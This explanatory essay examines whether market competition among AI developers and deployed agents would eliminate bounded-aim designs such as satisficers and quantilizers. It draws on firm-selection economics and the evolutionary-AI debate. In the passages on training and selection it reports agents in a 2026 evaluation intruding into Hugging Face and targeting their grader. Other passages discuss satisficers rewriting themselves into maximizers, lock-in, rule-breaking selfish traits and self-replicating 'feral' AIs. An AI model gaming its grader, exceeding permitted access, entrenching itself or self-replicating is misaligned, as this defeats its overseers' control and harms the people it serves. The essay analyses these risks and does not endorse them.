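# Whether competition among AI developers and deployed agents would eliminate bounded-aim designs

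## Bounded-aim designs and the argument that competition removes them

A bounded-aim design is an AI agent that pursues a limited target or optimizes only to a limited degree. A maximizer, by contrast, picks whatever action it expects to score highest on its objective. Some AI safety researchers favour bounded aims because an agent that optimizes very hard for an imperfect objective can produce results nobody wanted. The commercial objection is that customers and developers may prefer agents that optimize harder, in which case bounded designs would disappear however safe they are.

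Suppose two purchasing agents each work for a hospital that spends €1 million a year on supplies. The ten-percent agent is told to cut costs by 10 percent and stop. It renegotiates the contracts for gloves and printer paper, which brings spending down to €900,000, and then stops. The cost-minimizing agent is told to cut costs as far as it can. It makes the same two deals, then drops the backup syringe supplier, reduces the stockroom to three days' worth of supplies, and pays every invoice on the last legal day. Its hospital spends €820,000 that year. If next year's buyers compare the two products only on annual spending, they will choose the cost minimizer because it saved €80,000 more. Most of the dispute is about whether buyers would compare them that way and what happens in the year the only syringe supplier fails.

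### Limits on targets, on effort and on conduct

The ten-percent agent has a limited target. This idea is older than AI safety. An agent that accepts any option meeting a set threshold (the "aspiration level") is called a satisficer, and the rule it follows is called satisficing. Byron, in *Satisficing and Maximizing*, traces the idea to Herbert Simon's essay "A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice", where Simon contended that the classic rules of choice demand calculating skills that no human has. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give a modern version, in which the agent receives an "aspiration set" of acceptable results instead of a reward to maximize. In their example, the agent must buy ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples in any mix, for at most €1 apiece. With *o* oranges, *a* apples and a total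 cost of *c*, the set is {(*o*, *a*, *c*): *o*, *a* ≥ 0; *c* ≤ *o* + *a* = 10}. Paying €9.80 or €7 for the ten pieces would satisfy the aspiration, which gives no preference to the cheaper purchase.

Limited optimization pressure is a different property, which concerns how hard an agent pushes on its objective, whatever the objective is. Any method that limits this pressure is called mild optimization. The forum wiki entry *Mild optimization* gives the example of an agent that, asked for one pink car, paints one car pink and stops, without trying to raise its score by tiny amounts. The best-known proposal is the quantilizer, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) introduced as the work of its researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction *q* of actions, as ranked by its objective and weighted by a trusted base distribution,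 such as the actions human purchasers ordinarily take. Even if its objective were "spend as little as possible", with no target, it would still tend to choose a good but recognizable purchasing plan. A KL penalty, a training term that penalizes a model for drifting from a reference model, has a similar purpose.

Limits on permitted conduct differ from bounded aims because they restrict the means an agent may use. An agent that obeys the rule "Never buy from an unlicensed supplier" can still pursue every remaining saving. Hendrycks (2023) is referring to limits of this kind when he argues, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, that agents with weaker side-constraints will generally outperform agents with stronger ones. Most of the available evidence on competition concerns conduct rules or training penalties, and it should be applied to bounded aims with care. A conduct rule puts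 an agent's owner at a disadvantage when breaking it would be profitable, whereas a limited target does so whenever there is more to gain beyond it, which for a purchasing agent could be every week.

An agent with a small footprint may still not be mild. *Mild optimization* points out that a low-impact agent might try as hard as it can to drive its side effects to zero. Limited computing power doesn't imply a limited aim either. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call an agent bounded-optimal if its program solves the optimization problem set by its hardware and environment, so such an agent does the best it can with what it has. Similarly, a buyer who stops collecting quotes because another hour of searching would cost more than it saves is still optimizing.

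One current proposal is a borderline case of a bounded-aim design. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to value extra resources less and less as they gain more. Its running example is the utility function *u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), where *w* is wealth in dollars. An agent with this function prefers a certain $40 (utility 0.33) to an even chance of $100 or nothing (expected utility 0.32). It is strictly a maximizer and always prefers more money, but its utility has an upper limit, so enormous prizes attract it little.

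### Why a threshold does not guarantee restraint

A threshold specifies which results are acceptable but not how to achieve them. The hospital could reach its 10 percent by spending less on gloves and paper, or by cancelling maintenance on the backup generator. Dima and colleagues see this as an opportunity, because designers can add separate safety criteria for choosing among the many plans that fulfil the aspiration. Without such criteria, the agent could choose any of these plans. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) models a satisficer as an agent that picks uniformly at random among the options above its threshold. If the outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 and the threshold is 3, the agent makes the same choice as a maximizer, the outcome worth 10, half the time.

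The effect of a threshold also depends on what it applies to. If the purchasing agent scores 1 when savings reach 10 percent and 0 otherwise, this seemingly bounded design can still use resources without limit. Outcomes are uncertain, so the agent ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance, and it can always try to raise the probability further. *Mild optimization* describes a repair, which is to accept any plan whose expected score is at least 0.95. The agent may then stop early, but it may also pick a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success, since that meets the threshold too.

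Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, pointed out that a maximizer does at least as well on a given objective, in expectation, as a satisficer with the same objective. Becoming a maximizer is therefore an easy way for a satisficer that can modify itself to reach its threshold. A commenter gave an example. Sally accepts any option with an expected prize of at least nine paperclips. She enters a game that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers nine, and then ten if she turns down the nine. As a satisficer, Sally would take the nine, so before the toss her expected prize is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. If she rewrites herself as a maximizer, she will hold out for ten, which raises her expected prize to 9 and meets her threshold.

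Other commenters objected that an agent already above its threshold has no reason to rewrite anything. Armstrong replied that an agent for which this always held would never get anything done. Another objection is that an agent that chooses whole strategies in advance would plan to refuse the nine paperclips, with no need to rewrite itself. That seems right, but the agent then behaves like a maximizer anyway, at least in Sally's game. Another commenter raised a more basic problem with the definition of a satisficer, since people use the word for two different kinds of agent. One kind wants its *expected* number of paperclips to reach nine, and it will accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips because the expectation is ten. The other kind counts no paperclip beyond the ninth and maximizes the expectation of that capped number, so it will refuse the same gamble.

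For a purchasing agent, Armstrong's problem is more likely to take the form of subcontracting, in which the ten-percent agent hands the job to a cost-minimizing product that is cheap, quick and sure to reach the 10 percent target. MIRI suggested that a quantilizer may avoid this, provided that delegating to a maximizer is bizarre under its base distribution. Product labels are poor evidence in any study of competition, because an agent sold as "target-based" may be a maximizer in practice. Its commercial success would then not be evidence about whether bounded-aim designs can compete.

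### The elimination argument

Set out as premises, the argument that competition removes bounded designs runs as follows.

1. Designs vary: some agents have bounded aims and others maximize.
2. Bounded designs perform worse on the measures that buyers and developers use.
3. Performance governs which designs people copy, buy and fund.
4. Nothing offsets the disadvantage. Accident costs, laws, agreements and customers' tastes do not favour restraint strongly enough to make up for it.

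If all four hold for long enough, bounded designs shrink to a negligible share.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests a related but stronger conclusion, that highly capable AIs in a hyper-competitive environment might converge on a single utility function optimized for survival, while any AI without it would die. On that view, competition would eliminate most maximizers as well as bounded-aim designs. The paper's example is a paperclip maximizer that gradually reduces the weight it gives to paperclips. Competition favours agents that pursue what it rewards, and maximizing something else does not protect an agent. In the hospital example, the cost minimizer beats the ten-percent agent because hospitals look at costs.

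People who want bounded designs disagree about whether they perform worse. MIRI conceded that an agent that avoids extreme strategies gives up some of the benefits of capable AI along with some of the risks. Forethought, by contrast, argues that risk-averse AIs could be about as useful as risk-neutral ones. It notes that hedge funds employ traders who are cautious with their own money, and structure bonuses so that those traders take risks with the fund's. It adds that an agent that values each additional dollar less than the last need not work less hard to earn it. This is a fair reply for risk-averse agents, but it does little to defend the ten-percent agent, which is designed to stop working.

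There may also be no single ranking of designs. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility that one type of agent collaborates best with its own kind while another does best in competition against the first. A bounded agent's performance would then depend on which agents its rivals had deployed.

### What selection requires, and what that means for software

A population changes by selection when some variants are kept, copied or funded more than others. Market selection works through customers, profits and bankruptcy, whether or not anyone intends the result. Developer choice is an AI company's deliberate decision about what its agents aim at, even when the company is under commercial pressure. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, quotes the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect survival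 and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents.

Software easily meets the condition of variation, since switching between "by 10 percent" and "as far as you can" takes a one-line edit. Inheritance seems just as easy when the bounded aim is built into the model, because copies of a model are exact and new models reuse old training data, code and reward functions. But if the 10 percent target is in the hospital's own instructions, a developer who copies the model does not copy the target, and selection among models would leave it untouched. Differential success means that some designs win more renewals, run in more copies, or get a larger budget for their successor.

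*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models how a type's success affects its numbers. Each type has an expected log growth rate, and the gap between two types' rates sets how fast the logarithm of their ratio changes, with random fluctuations of order √*k* around that trend after *k* generations. Any lasting advantage, however small, therefore wins eventually, but this can take a long time. An advantage of 0.01 per generation exceeds fluctuations of about √*k* only after some 10,000 generations. Ruin also greatly reduces log growth, so a type with a higher average return can still lose out if it is occasionally wiped out.

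Arthur's own contribution is to show that selection can work on a single changing system, without a population. The system's features must vary randomly, some states must last longer than others, and each state must resemble recent ones. He gives the example of a combination lock with 23 letter wheels. Someone trying one random combination per second would need about 10²⁵ years to hit a given phrase, but only about ten minutes if they fixed each correct letter as it turned up. Arthur contrasts this with a sieve, which filters a fixed set of beads and generates nothing new. Hospitals choosing among ten finished products are like the sieve. A developer that keeps adjusting one product and retains each change that raises revenue is much closer to the lock, although its adjustments are partly deliberate, whereas Arthur's are random.

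### Two routes, at two levels

Bounded designs could therefore disappear because they lose market share to maximizers, or because developers and training processes turn them into maximizers. Either can happen to companies or to deployed agents.

| | Loss of market share | Retraining toward maximization |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | A developer that sells only bounded agents loses its customers and closes | The developer survives by changing what it trains its agents to do |
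| **Deployed agents** | Users run fewer copies of the bounded agent and more of its rival | Further training on profit or savings wears the limit away, perhaps without anyone deciding that it should |

The routes leave different evidence. When a company retrains its product, no firm fails and no brand disappears, so bankruptcy statistics would not show the change. Shifts in the mix of agents can matter even if no single agent changes. In one worked scenario in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), mutually beneficial relations between humans and AIs end earlier when AI variants undergo selection than when the set of variants stays fixed.

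*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats reinforcement learning as selection inside a single model, in which training strengthens whichever internal patterns led to rewarded behaviour. The effect of retraining on a bounded aim then depends largely on where the reward stops rising. If the purchasing agent's training reward levels off at 10 percent savings, an inclination to stop there loses no reward. If every further euro saved earns reward, training pushes against stopping, but may not eliminate the inclination. The same post predicts that developers will not train AIs all the way to optimal behaviour, so less-rewarded motivations can survive. Developers also test their models and rework those that behave badly. This kind of selection acts on behaviour, however, and a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that near-identical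 behaviour in training can come from different motivations and lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, so an agent that stops at 10 percent in every test may or may not have a bounded aim.

Agents can also earn rewards without doing the work a buyer wants. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes an OpenAI capability evaluation from the summer of 2026 in which about 1,200 agents received cybersecurity tasks and some 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Independent investigators found that much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. They also documented refusals and restraint. The episode does not establish how the agents acquired the tendency to target the grading system or the tendency to hold back.

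### Which evidence tests which premise

How much designs vary depends partly on market structure, because a market with three suppliers may offer very few variants. Researchers can directly test the premise that bounded designs perform worse by comparing quantilizers, KL-penalized models and aspiration-based agents with their unrestricted counterparts, and by having models compete in business and trading. High-frequency trading, ad bidding and automated pricing provide evidence from real markets, though the algorithms there differ more often in speed and aggressiveness than in whether they have a stopping point.

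Economists have long studied how reliably markets shift business toward more productive companies, and this history of ordinary firms bears on whether performance governs copying and funding. Experiments that impose market selection on language-model agents test the same link under controlled conditions. For the retraining route, the closest evidence is what AI developers did when users wanted something less restrained than planned.

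Accident reports matter most to the premise that nothing offsets a bounded-aim design's disadvantage, as does the question of who pays for accidents. A hospital has more reason to prefer the ten-percent agent if it bears the cost of an empty syringe cupboard itself than if its patients or an insurer do. Formal models can add losses that hit all copies of an agent at once because the copies behave alike. Agreements and standards also bear on this premise, because a limit that binds every seller removes the penalty for being the only one whose agent stops.

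## What the evidence on firms shows and how much of it applies to AI

The claim that competition removes everyone who fails to maximize comes from a debate about companies. Economists usually trace it to Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman, but the two men made different claims, and the weaker one leaves much more room for bounded designs to survive.

### Profitable enough or as profitable as possible

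Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists could predict how an industry would change without assuming that anyone in it maximized anything. Profitable firms stay in business and loss-making firms disappear, whatever their owners intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where the remaining traffic will be. Firms need a positive profit to survive, and Alchian complained that people confused this with a maximum profit. A firm only has to beat its actual competitors, just as the least lazy runner wins a race in which everyone loafs. By that standard, a developer of bounded agents could last indefinitely if it covered its costs.

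Alchian also gave luck a large role. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins and each pair plays until both players have won the same number of tosses. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A company's long life is therefore weak evidence that it had a good strategy, unless we know how many companies started out.

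Friedman (1953) made a bolder claim in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. He wrote that a business whose behaviour fits "rational and informed maximization of returns" will prosper and expand, while any other will lose resources and need outside money to survive (quoted in Blume and Easley, 2002, *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*). He concluded that economists may assume that firms maximize returns, and he dismissed asking businessmen how they made decisions, comparing it to asking octogenarians for the secret of long life. Both evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximization now claim Alchian's paper as support, according to *One analogy can hide another* (2009).

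In 1951, Stephen Enke linked the two positions by arguing that where firms compete actively, only those close to the optimum will earn enough to survive in the long run (quoted in Blume and Easley, *Market Competition and Selection*, 2007). How far a firm can fall short of the optimum and still survive then depends on how intense the competition is.

The economist Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument in his 1964 dissertation. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalls that he built simple models of an evolving industry and found that the conclusion depended on assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. Firms need stable routines, because selection can't consistently favor a rule if a firm profits from it one year and follows another the next. The rule also has to survive the firm's growth, so that a second factory runs like the first.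 Finally, profits have to pay for expansion, because a maximizer that hands all its earnings to its owners won't outgrow its competitors.

Under these conditions, Friedman's argument holds up fairly well. In Blume and Easley's 2002 model, firms can grow only out of retained earnings. If two owners are equally patient and one firm consistently earns a higher return by maximizing profit, it drives the other out. This result can fail once the model includes investors, because investors with mistaken expectations may keep funding firms that don't maximize profit without going broke.

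### How much inefficiency markets tolerate

Economists usually measure the gap between surviving competitors by total factor productivity, the output a plant gets from a given quantity of labour, capital and materials. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reports that in the average narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as the plant at the 10th. In China and India the average ratio exceeds 5 to 1. *The Dispersion of High- and Low-Productivity Firms Within an Industry* (Conversable Economist, 2019) reports that in the computer industry, a firm at the 75th percentile is 400 percent more productive than one at the 25th. Some of this may be mismeasurement, since productivity is calculated as the output that recorded inputs don't explain, and unrecorded differences in the quality of machines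 or materials can look like differences in how well firms use them.

Productivity gaps between plants also last. Studies that predict a plant's productivity from its level a year earlier find that a plant typically keeps 60 to 80 percent of its lead or lag. If that rate held, half of a plant's gap would close in roughly one and a half to three years. Selection still operates, however, and Syverson calls it a robust finding across almost all countries, periods and industries that more productive businesses are more likely to survive.

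The hospital with the cost-minimizing purchasing agent spends only about 9 percent less than the one with the ten-percent agent. Manufacturers stay in business despite far larger differences in performance. Syverson measured performance, though, and the managers of a plant at the 10th percentile may be trying as hard as they can. His figures bear on how far a plant can lag behind its competitors and still survive, but they are not evidence that firms with deliberately limited aims survive.

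Syverson, Lucia Foster and John Haltiwanger separated plants' physical output from their revenue and found that whether a plant closes depends on its profitability rather than on its efficiency as such. More efficient plants tend to charge less, so some of their advantage goes to customers, while a less efficient plant with loyal buyers can do well. *Trade Reforms and Market Selection*, by Eslava, Haltiwanger and colleagues, split the profit margins of Colombian plants into productivity, demand, mark-ups and input costs, and found that each helped explain which plants closed. It then used differences in how tariffs changed across sectors after Colombia's trade reform, and found that productivity and the other components had stronger effects on closure where international competition increased.

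That second result favours Enke's view. A hospital that trusts the ten-percent agent might pay more for it, which could keep the developer profitable despite the smaller savings, but tougher competition would make those profits harder to sustain.

Surveys of management help to explain why the gaps don't close. *What Drives Differences in Management?* (Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues, 2017), which uses a survey of 32,000 US manufacturing plants, attributes about a fifth of the spread in productivity to differences in structured management practices. That is about as much as it attributes to research and development and twice as much as to information technology. Competition is one of four influences the paper identifies on how well plants are run, and the four together account for only about a third of the differences. The most relevant finding for AI is that 40 percent of the variation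 in management is between plants of the same firm. These firms have failed to copy the practices of their own better-run plants, even though they have good reason to do so.

### When profit maximizers lose

In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) proved that a profit-maximizing firm in their model is certain to go bankrupt eventually. The firm has a random income and a reserve of capital, and it fails when the reserve reaches zero. Profit means the expected value of all payouts to the owners, with later payouts discounted. Owners don't receive the money held in reserve, so the maximizer pays out everything above a certain level. Its reserve never grows past that level, and a run of losses eventually wipes it out. A firm that pays out less than it earns on average can last forever. If it earns *m* a year on average with variance *s*, pays out *w*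 (less than *m*) and starts with a reserve of *y*, its chance of never failing is 1 − e^(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*). With *m* = 1, *s* = 4 and *y* = 5, measured in millions of euros, that chance is 39 percent if the firm pays out 0.8 a year and 71 percent if it pays out 0.5. Investors will fund some such firms whenever the market return is lower than the best firms could offer. After a long time, almost all surviving firms are ones that did not maximize profit.

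This supports bounded designs less than it first seems to. The surviving firms last because they hoard, and the policy with the best chance of survival pays out nothing. An AI agent that followed this pattern would accumulate resources without limit, which is close to what people who want bounded aims are trying to prevent. Dutta and Radner's result also concerns the number of firms, and the distribution of wealth can be different. They mention a related model, by Dutta and Sundaram, in which survival-minded firms come to dominate the population while the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth.

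Blume and Easley reached a different result for investors in 1992, which their 2007 survey summarizes. Asset markets favour the investor whose share of total wealth grows fastest, who may not be the one with the highest expected profit. Suppose one fund doubles its capital in good years and loses 60 percent in bad years, and the two are equally likely. Its expected return is 20 percent a year, while another fund earns a steady 5 percent. After ten good years and ten bad ones, the first fund has 11 percent of its original capital and the second has 265 percent. The winner in Blume and Easley's model saves at least as large a share of its wealth as anyone else and spreads its investments according to the true probabilities. An investor who maximizes the logarithm of wealth can behave this way.

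A logarithmic investor values each extra euro less than the last, so it has more in common with Forethought's risk-averse AIs than with the ten-percent agent, although its utility has no upper limit. An investor that stopped reinvesting once it reached a target would steadily lose its share of wealth to a logarithmic one. Risk aversion itself may not threaten survival. Blume and Easley report that in economies with limited total resources, where traders can insure against every contingency, survival depends on patience and accurate beliefs, not on attitudes to risk. Without such insurance, even traders with accurate beliefs can fail to survive. These results apply much better to an AI that trades with its own capital than to a purchasing agent, whose savings belong to the hospital.

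### Which brakes on selection carry over to AI

Weak firms survive partly because rivals imitate badly, new competitors arrive slowly, owners put up with disappointing returns and customers don't treat products as interchangeable. Syverson (2004) notes that transport costs keep customers from switching freely between suppliers even of ice, which probably varies little from plant to plant. None of these studies covers AI companies or deployed agents, so applying them to AI requires some inference about how developers make and sell software.

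| Brake on selection | Ordinary firms | AI companies | Deployed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Imperfect imitation** | Strong; good management often fails to spread even within one firm | Moderate; rivals can study a product and hire its engineers, but a closed model's weights stay private | Weak within one developer, which can copy an agent exactly |
| **Slow entry** | Strong where a newcomer must build a plant | Strong for companies that train large models, weak for those that build on someone else's | Weak; a new variant may need only new instructions |
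| **Owners' tolerance** | Present; investors can keep non-maximizers alive | Present while investors accept losses or founders keep control | Weaker; a user can drop an agent without closing a business |
| **Differentiated products** | Often strong, through location, brand or service | Present, through trust, security and links to customers' systems | Varies; weak when several agents do the same easily measured job |

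By this reasoning, the evidence from firms applies reasonably well to AI companies but rather poorly to the agents they deploy. A developer might survive for years despite losing some revenue by selling bounded products, as inefficient factories do. An individual agent design is less protected from competition, unless it is built into a hospital's systems or its buyers have priorities other than saving the most money.

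The biggest difference between firms and AI agents is how easily they can be copied. Dutta and Radner name one case in which the market selection argument does hold, when the most productive firm can be replicated instantly and without limit. Investors would then put their money into copies of it and never fund a firm that didn't maximize profit. Any delay in copying, however short, lets some of those other firms survive. No factory comes close to meeting this condition, but a developer with spare computing capacity nearly does, because it can start a thousand more copies of its best agent without training more managers. Rival developers still face a delay, because they have to work out how to build an agent as good.

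Exact copying does not itself favour maximizers. If hospitals prefer the ten-percent agent, its developer can copy it as quickly as a maximizer, with the limit intact. But Alchian pointed out that firms often innovate by accident when they imitate a competitor badly, and exact copying removes that source of variety. New variants then have to come from people or training processes that change the agent.

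Developers can also iterate faster than manufacturers and learn more from each attempt. Alchian doubted that trial and error would lead a business to its best policy. To learn from a trial, a firm must compare the result with what its other options would have produced, which it can't do in a changing market. Even in a stable market, it may settle on a policy that beats any small variation but isn't the best available, like a nearsighted grasshopper that climbs to the top of one rock in a mound without ever reaching the top of the mound. A developer can largely avoid the first problem by running two versions of a purchasing agent through the same thousand simulated years and keeping the one with lower costs. The second problem remains, and the simulation may also leave something out. If the simulated syringe suppliers never fail, dropping the backup supplier will appear to save money without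 adding risk every time, and repeated testing will entrench the mistake.

The remaining difference is that someone chooses an agent's aim. In Alchian's account, motives hardly matter. Edith Penrose objected that competition presupposes people who seek profits. According to HET Website's *The Maximization Debates*, Alchian replied that she had confused intended profits with realized ones, because the market selects on results whether or not anyone sought them. An AI developer, however, can decide what its agents are for before it sees any market results. It can keep a limit that loses some sales for as long as its owners allow. It can also remove the limit because it expects customers to leave, even if most would have stayed, and the ten-percent agent would then disappear without having lost a contract.

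## Natural selection or breeding: the dispute over what shapes AI agents

People who apply evolutionary theory to AI disagree mainly about how freely developers can choose an agent's aim. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, thinks competition leaves them little choice. His critics compare developers to dog breeders, who can successfully select for a gentle temperament. Both sides write mostly about selfish or domineering AIs, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to an agent with a bounded aim, such as one that stops at 10 percent.

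### From selection to selfishness

Hendrycks argues that AI meets all three of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, so selection is certain and only its strength is in doubt. He uses "fitness" to mean only how widely an agent spreads. He expects selection to be strong if AIs change quickly, come in many varieties and face intense economic or international competition.

He then argues that competition has already been eroding safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems taught themselves, performed better and were harder to understand, and large language models turned out to have abilities that their developers hadn't anticipated. The trend is real, but it is weak evidence that markets select against restraint. Deep learning won because it could do far more, and buyers never had the option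 of an equally capable transparent system.

The last step in Hendrycks's argument is that selection tends to favour selfish traits. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent propagate, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends this. Useful agents spread, but so do agents that only appear useful and agents so embedded in daily operations that nobody wants to remove them. Breaking rules can also help, because an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option open to one told "don't break the law", and some extra ones. Hendrycks doubts that the usual sources of altruism in nature would protect humans. Animals return favours, for instance, but very capable AIs would eventually have little to gain from human favours.

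Hendrycks's most relevant prediction for bounded aims does not depend on selfishness. A company whose AI has written successful advertisements from detailed briefs for a year may find it more efficient to ask for a new campaign. He speculates that instructions such as "make this layout more efficient" will give way to "find new ways to make money". The limit then disappears because the customer stops writing it into the instructions, possibly without any change to the model.

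### Why a selfish agent can still have a bounded aim

Suppose the ten-percent agent stores a hospital's contracts in a format no other product can read, and the hospital renews the agent every year because leaving would be expensive. Using that format is a selfish trait by Hendrycks's definition, yet the agent still stops at 10 percent. The cost minimizer would behave unselfishly if it advised the hospital to replace it with a cheaper program.

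A commenter on *AI and Evolution*, a forum post about Hendrycks's paper, argued that parents often care for a child out of concern for the child's welfare, which is altruistic in the ordinary sense, but that this care can be selfish in the evolutionary sense because it doesn't reduce the parent's fitness. An agent's effect on its own numbers therefore doesn't show what it is trying to achieve.

Hendrycks himself gives a reason to doubt that selection favours extreme aims. In an appendix, he argues that an AI obsessed with paperclips would not be very fit among AIs without that obsession. He adds that selfishness need not involve hoarding power or even self-preservation, because an agent may spread better by giving resources to its offspring.

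The argument needs three more premises to get from selfish traits to the elimination of bounded designs. First, the number of copies of an agent must keep rising with the amount it delivers, with no point at which buyers stop caring about getting more. Second, removing the limit on an agent's aim must be a better way to make it deliver more than raising the limit. Third, the unlimited aim must pass from one version to the next.

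If hospitals want bigger savings, a developer can sell an agent that stops at 15 percent, and the design is still bounded. This defence of bounded designs weakens if buyers keep asking for more. The target may eventually reach 40 percent, which no hospital can achieve, so the agent would never reach its stopping point.

### Developers as breeders

*The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) is the main philosophical reply to Hendrycks. It accepts that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but points out that dog breeding does too. Boudry and Friederich follow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in treating evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the most Darwinian cases, offspring inherit from a few parents, variations are small and nobody directs the process. AI developers, by contrast, borrow features from rivals, make large design changes and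 can partly predict what a change will do. They argue that Hendrycks uses a minimal definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only when selection is blind.

Boudry and Friederich judge whether something is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. People decide which AI systems to release, copy and retire, so current systems count as domesticated. Developers can discard a system that shows signs of selfishness, much as breeders have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. A domesticated system can still be dangerous. Breeders also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AIs for lethality. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money.

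Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection. He sees little use in separating artificial from natural selection, because people who choose between AIs mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive. Both positions make the result depend on the criteria people use, but they differ on whether competition forces people to use bad ones. Calling the process breeding therefore doesn't settle whether competition would force people to select against the ten-percent agent.

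Boudry and Friederich therefore look at how competition affected safety in two older industries. Airlines compete for passengers who care a great deal about safety, so they publish their safety records and investigate every accident. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures and led to costly settlements that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although early critics had expected competition to lower its safety standards.

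These cases show that competition need not make a technology more dangerous, but they don't show that customers alone will preserve restraint. Boudry and Friederich credit regulation and liability law as well as consumer preferences. They also cite analysts who think nuclear safety rules became excessive and held the industry back, so nuclear power is better evidence that restraint can survive at a commercial cost than that the market rewards it. Safe aircraft are also not examples of bounded-aim design, because an airline can meet every safety standard while trying to earn as much as possible.

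### The 2026 exchange over evolvable AI

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed this question in 2026 in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they define "evolvable AI" as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments.

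In Tierra, a simulation that illustrates the ecosystem case, programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and parasites and deception have evolved among them. The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests the result on benchmarks. Müller and his co-authors see such techniques as gradually moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people still decide which agents reproduce, because they chose the benchmarks. This distinction matters less for bounded aims than for ferality, because a benchmark that awards points for every additional bug fixed gives no credit for stopping early, whoever chose it.

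Müller and his co-authors also object that the breeding comparison assumes central control. When models are openly available, many users, hobbyists and competitors choose which variants to copy. A company may select for docility, but platforms that use its model may then select for engagement, and markets may reward an early release over a safe one. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, but by many breeders. Medieval farmers had no central programme either, and their separate choices produced many kinds of crop. He argues that such diversity makes AIs less likely to all converge on one type.

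This is one of the better arguments for the survival of bounded designs, since a few cautious hospitals could keep the ten-percent agent on the market. But it works only if buyers want different things, because a thousand hospitals that all rank products by annual spending would favor much the same products as a single hospital would.

Another objection is that breeders selected animals for coats, milk and meat, which barely affect how easy the animals are to control, whereas developers select AIs for cognitive ability. Boudry replies that chess programs now far outplay every grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. It is less reassuring about bounded aims, because a chess program stays within the game but looks for the strongest move it can find.

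Boudry condensed his criticism into a commentary for PNAS, "Domesticated, not feral". In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *Reply to Boudry* that human-controlled breeding can go wrong too. Developers will have to judge increasingly complex AIs by their outward behaviour, and such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a cost minimizer relies on a single supplier for a hospital's syringes, and that supplier has a 2 percent chance of failing in any year. A trial covering 20 independent hospital-years has a 67 percent chance of including no failure (0.98²⁰). A breeder who relied on that trial would probably keep the cost minimizer, without any ill intent.

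Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that judging AIs by their behaviour is "not without risk", but notes that breeders worked this way for millennia. He and Friederich had already mentioned an example of the risk, potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. He also thinks the debate confuses the lasting drives of evolved creatures with the programmed goals of software, which he describes as narrow and dependent on context. If he is right, AI agents are less likely to seize resources for purposes of their own. But a goal can be narrow in subject and still unlimited in degree, as in "spend as little as possible on hospital supplies".

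The two sides also disagree about how close AI agents are to going feral. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in host computers. They concede that this copying is not yet a result of evolution, but say it allows a transition to an ecosystem. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but expects an arms race between feral AIs and well-behaved ones sent to hunt them down, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. A feral agent would have no customers, so buyers' preference for restraint could not preserve the limits on its aims.

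Keeping humans in control of replication would not protect bounded-aim designs. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and his co-authors want this control to be centralized, absolute and complete. That would keep AI agents from going feral, but whoever held the control could still sell only cost minimizers.

### What customers would pay a breeder to produce

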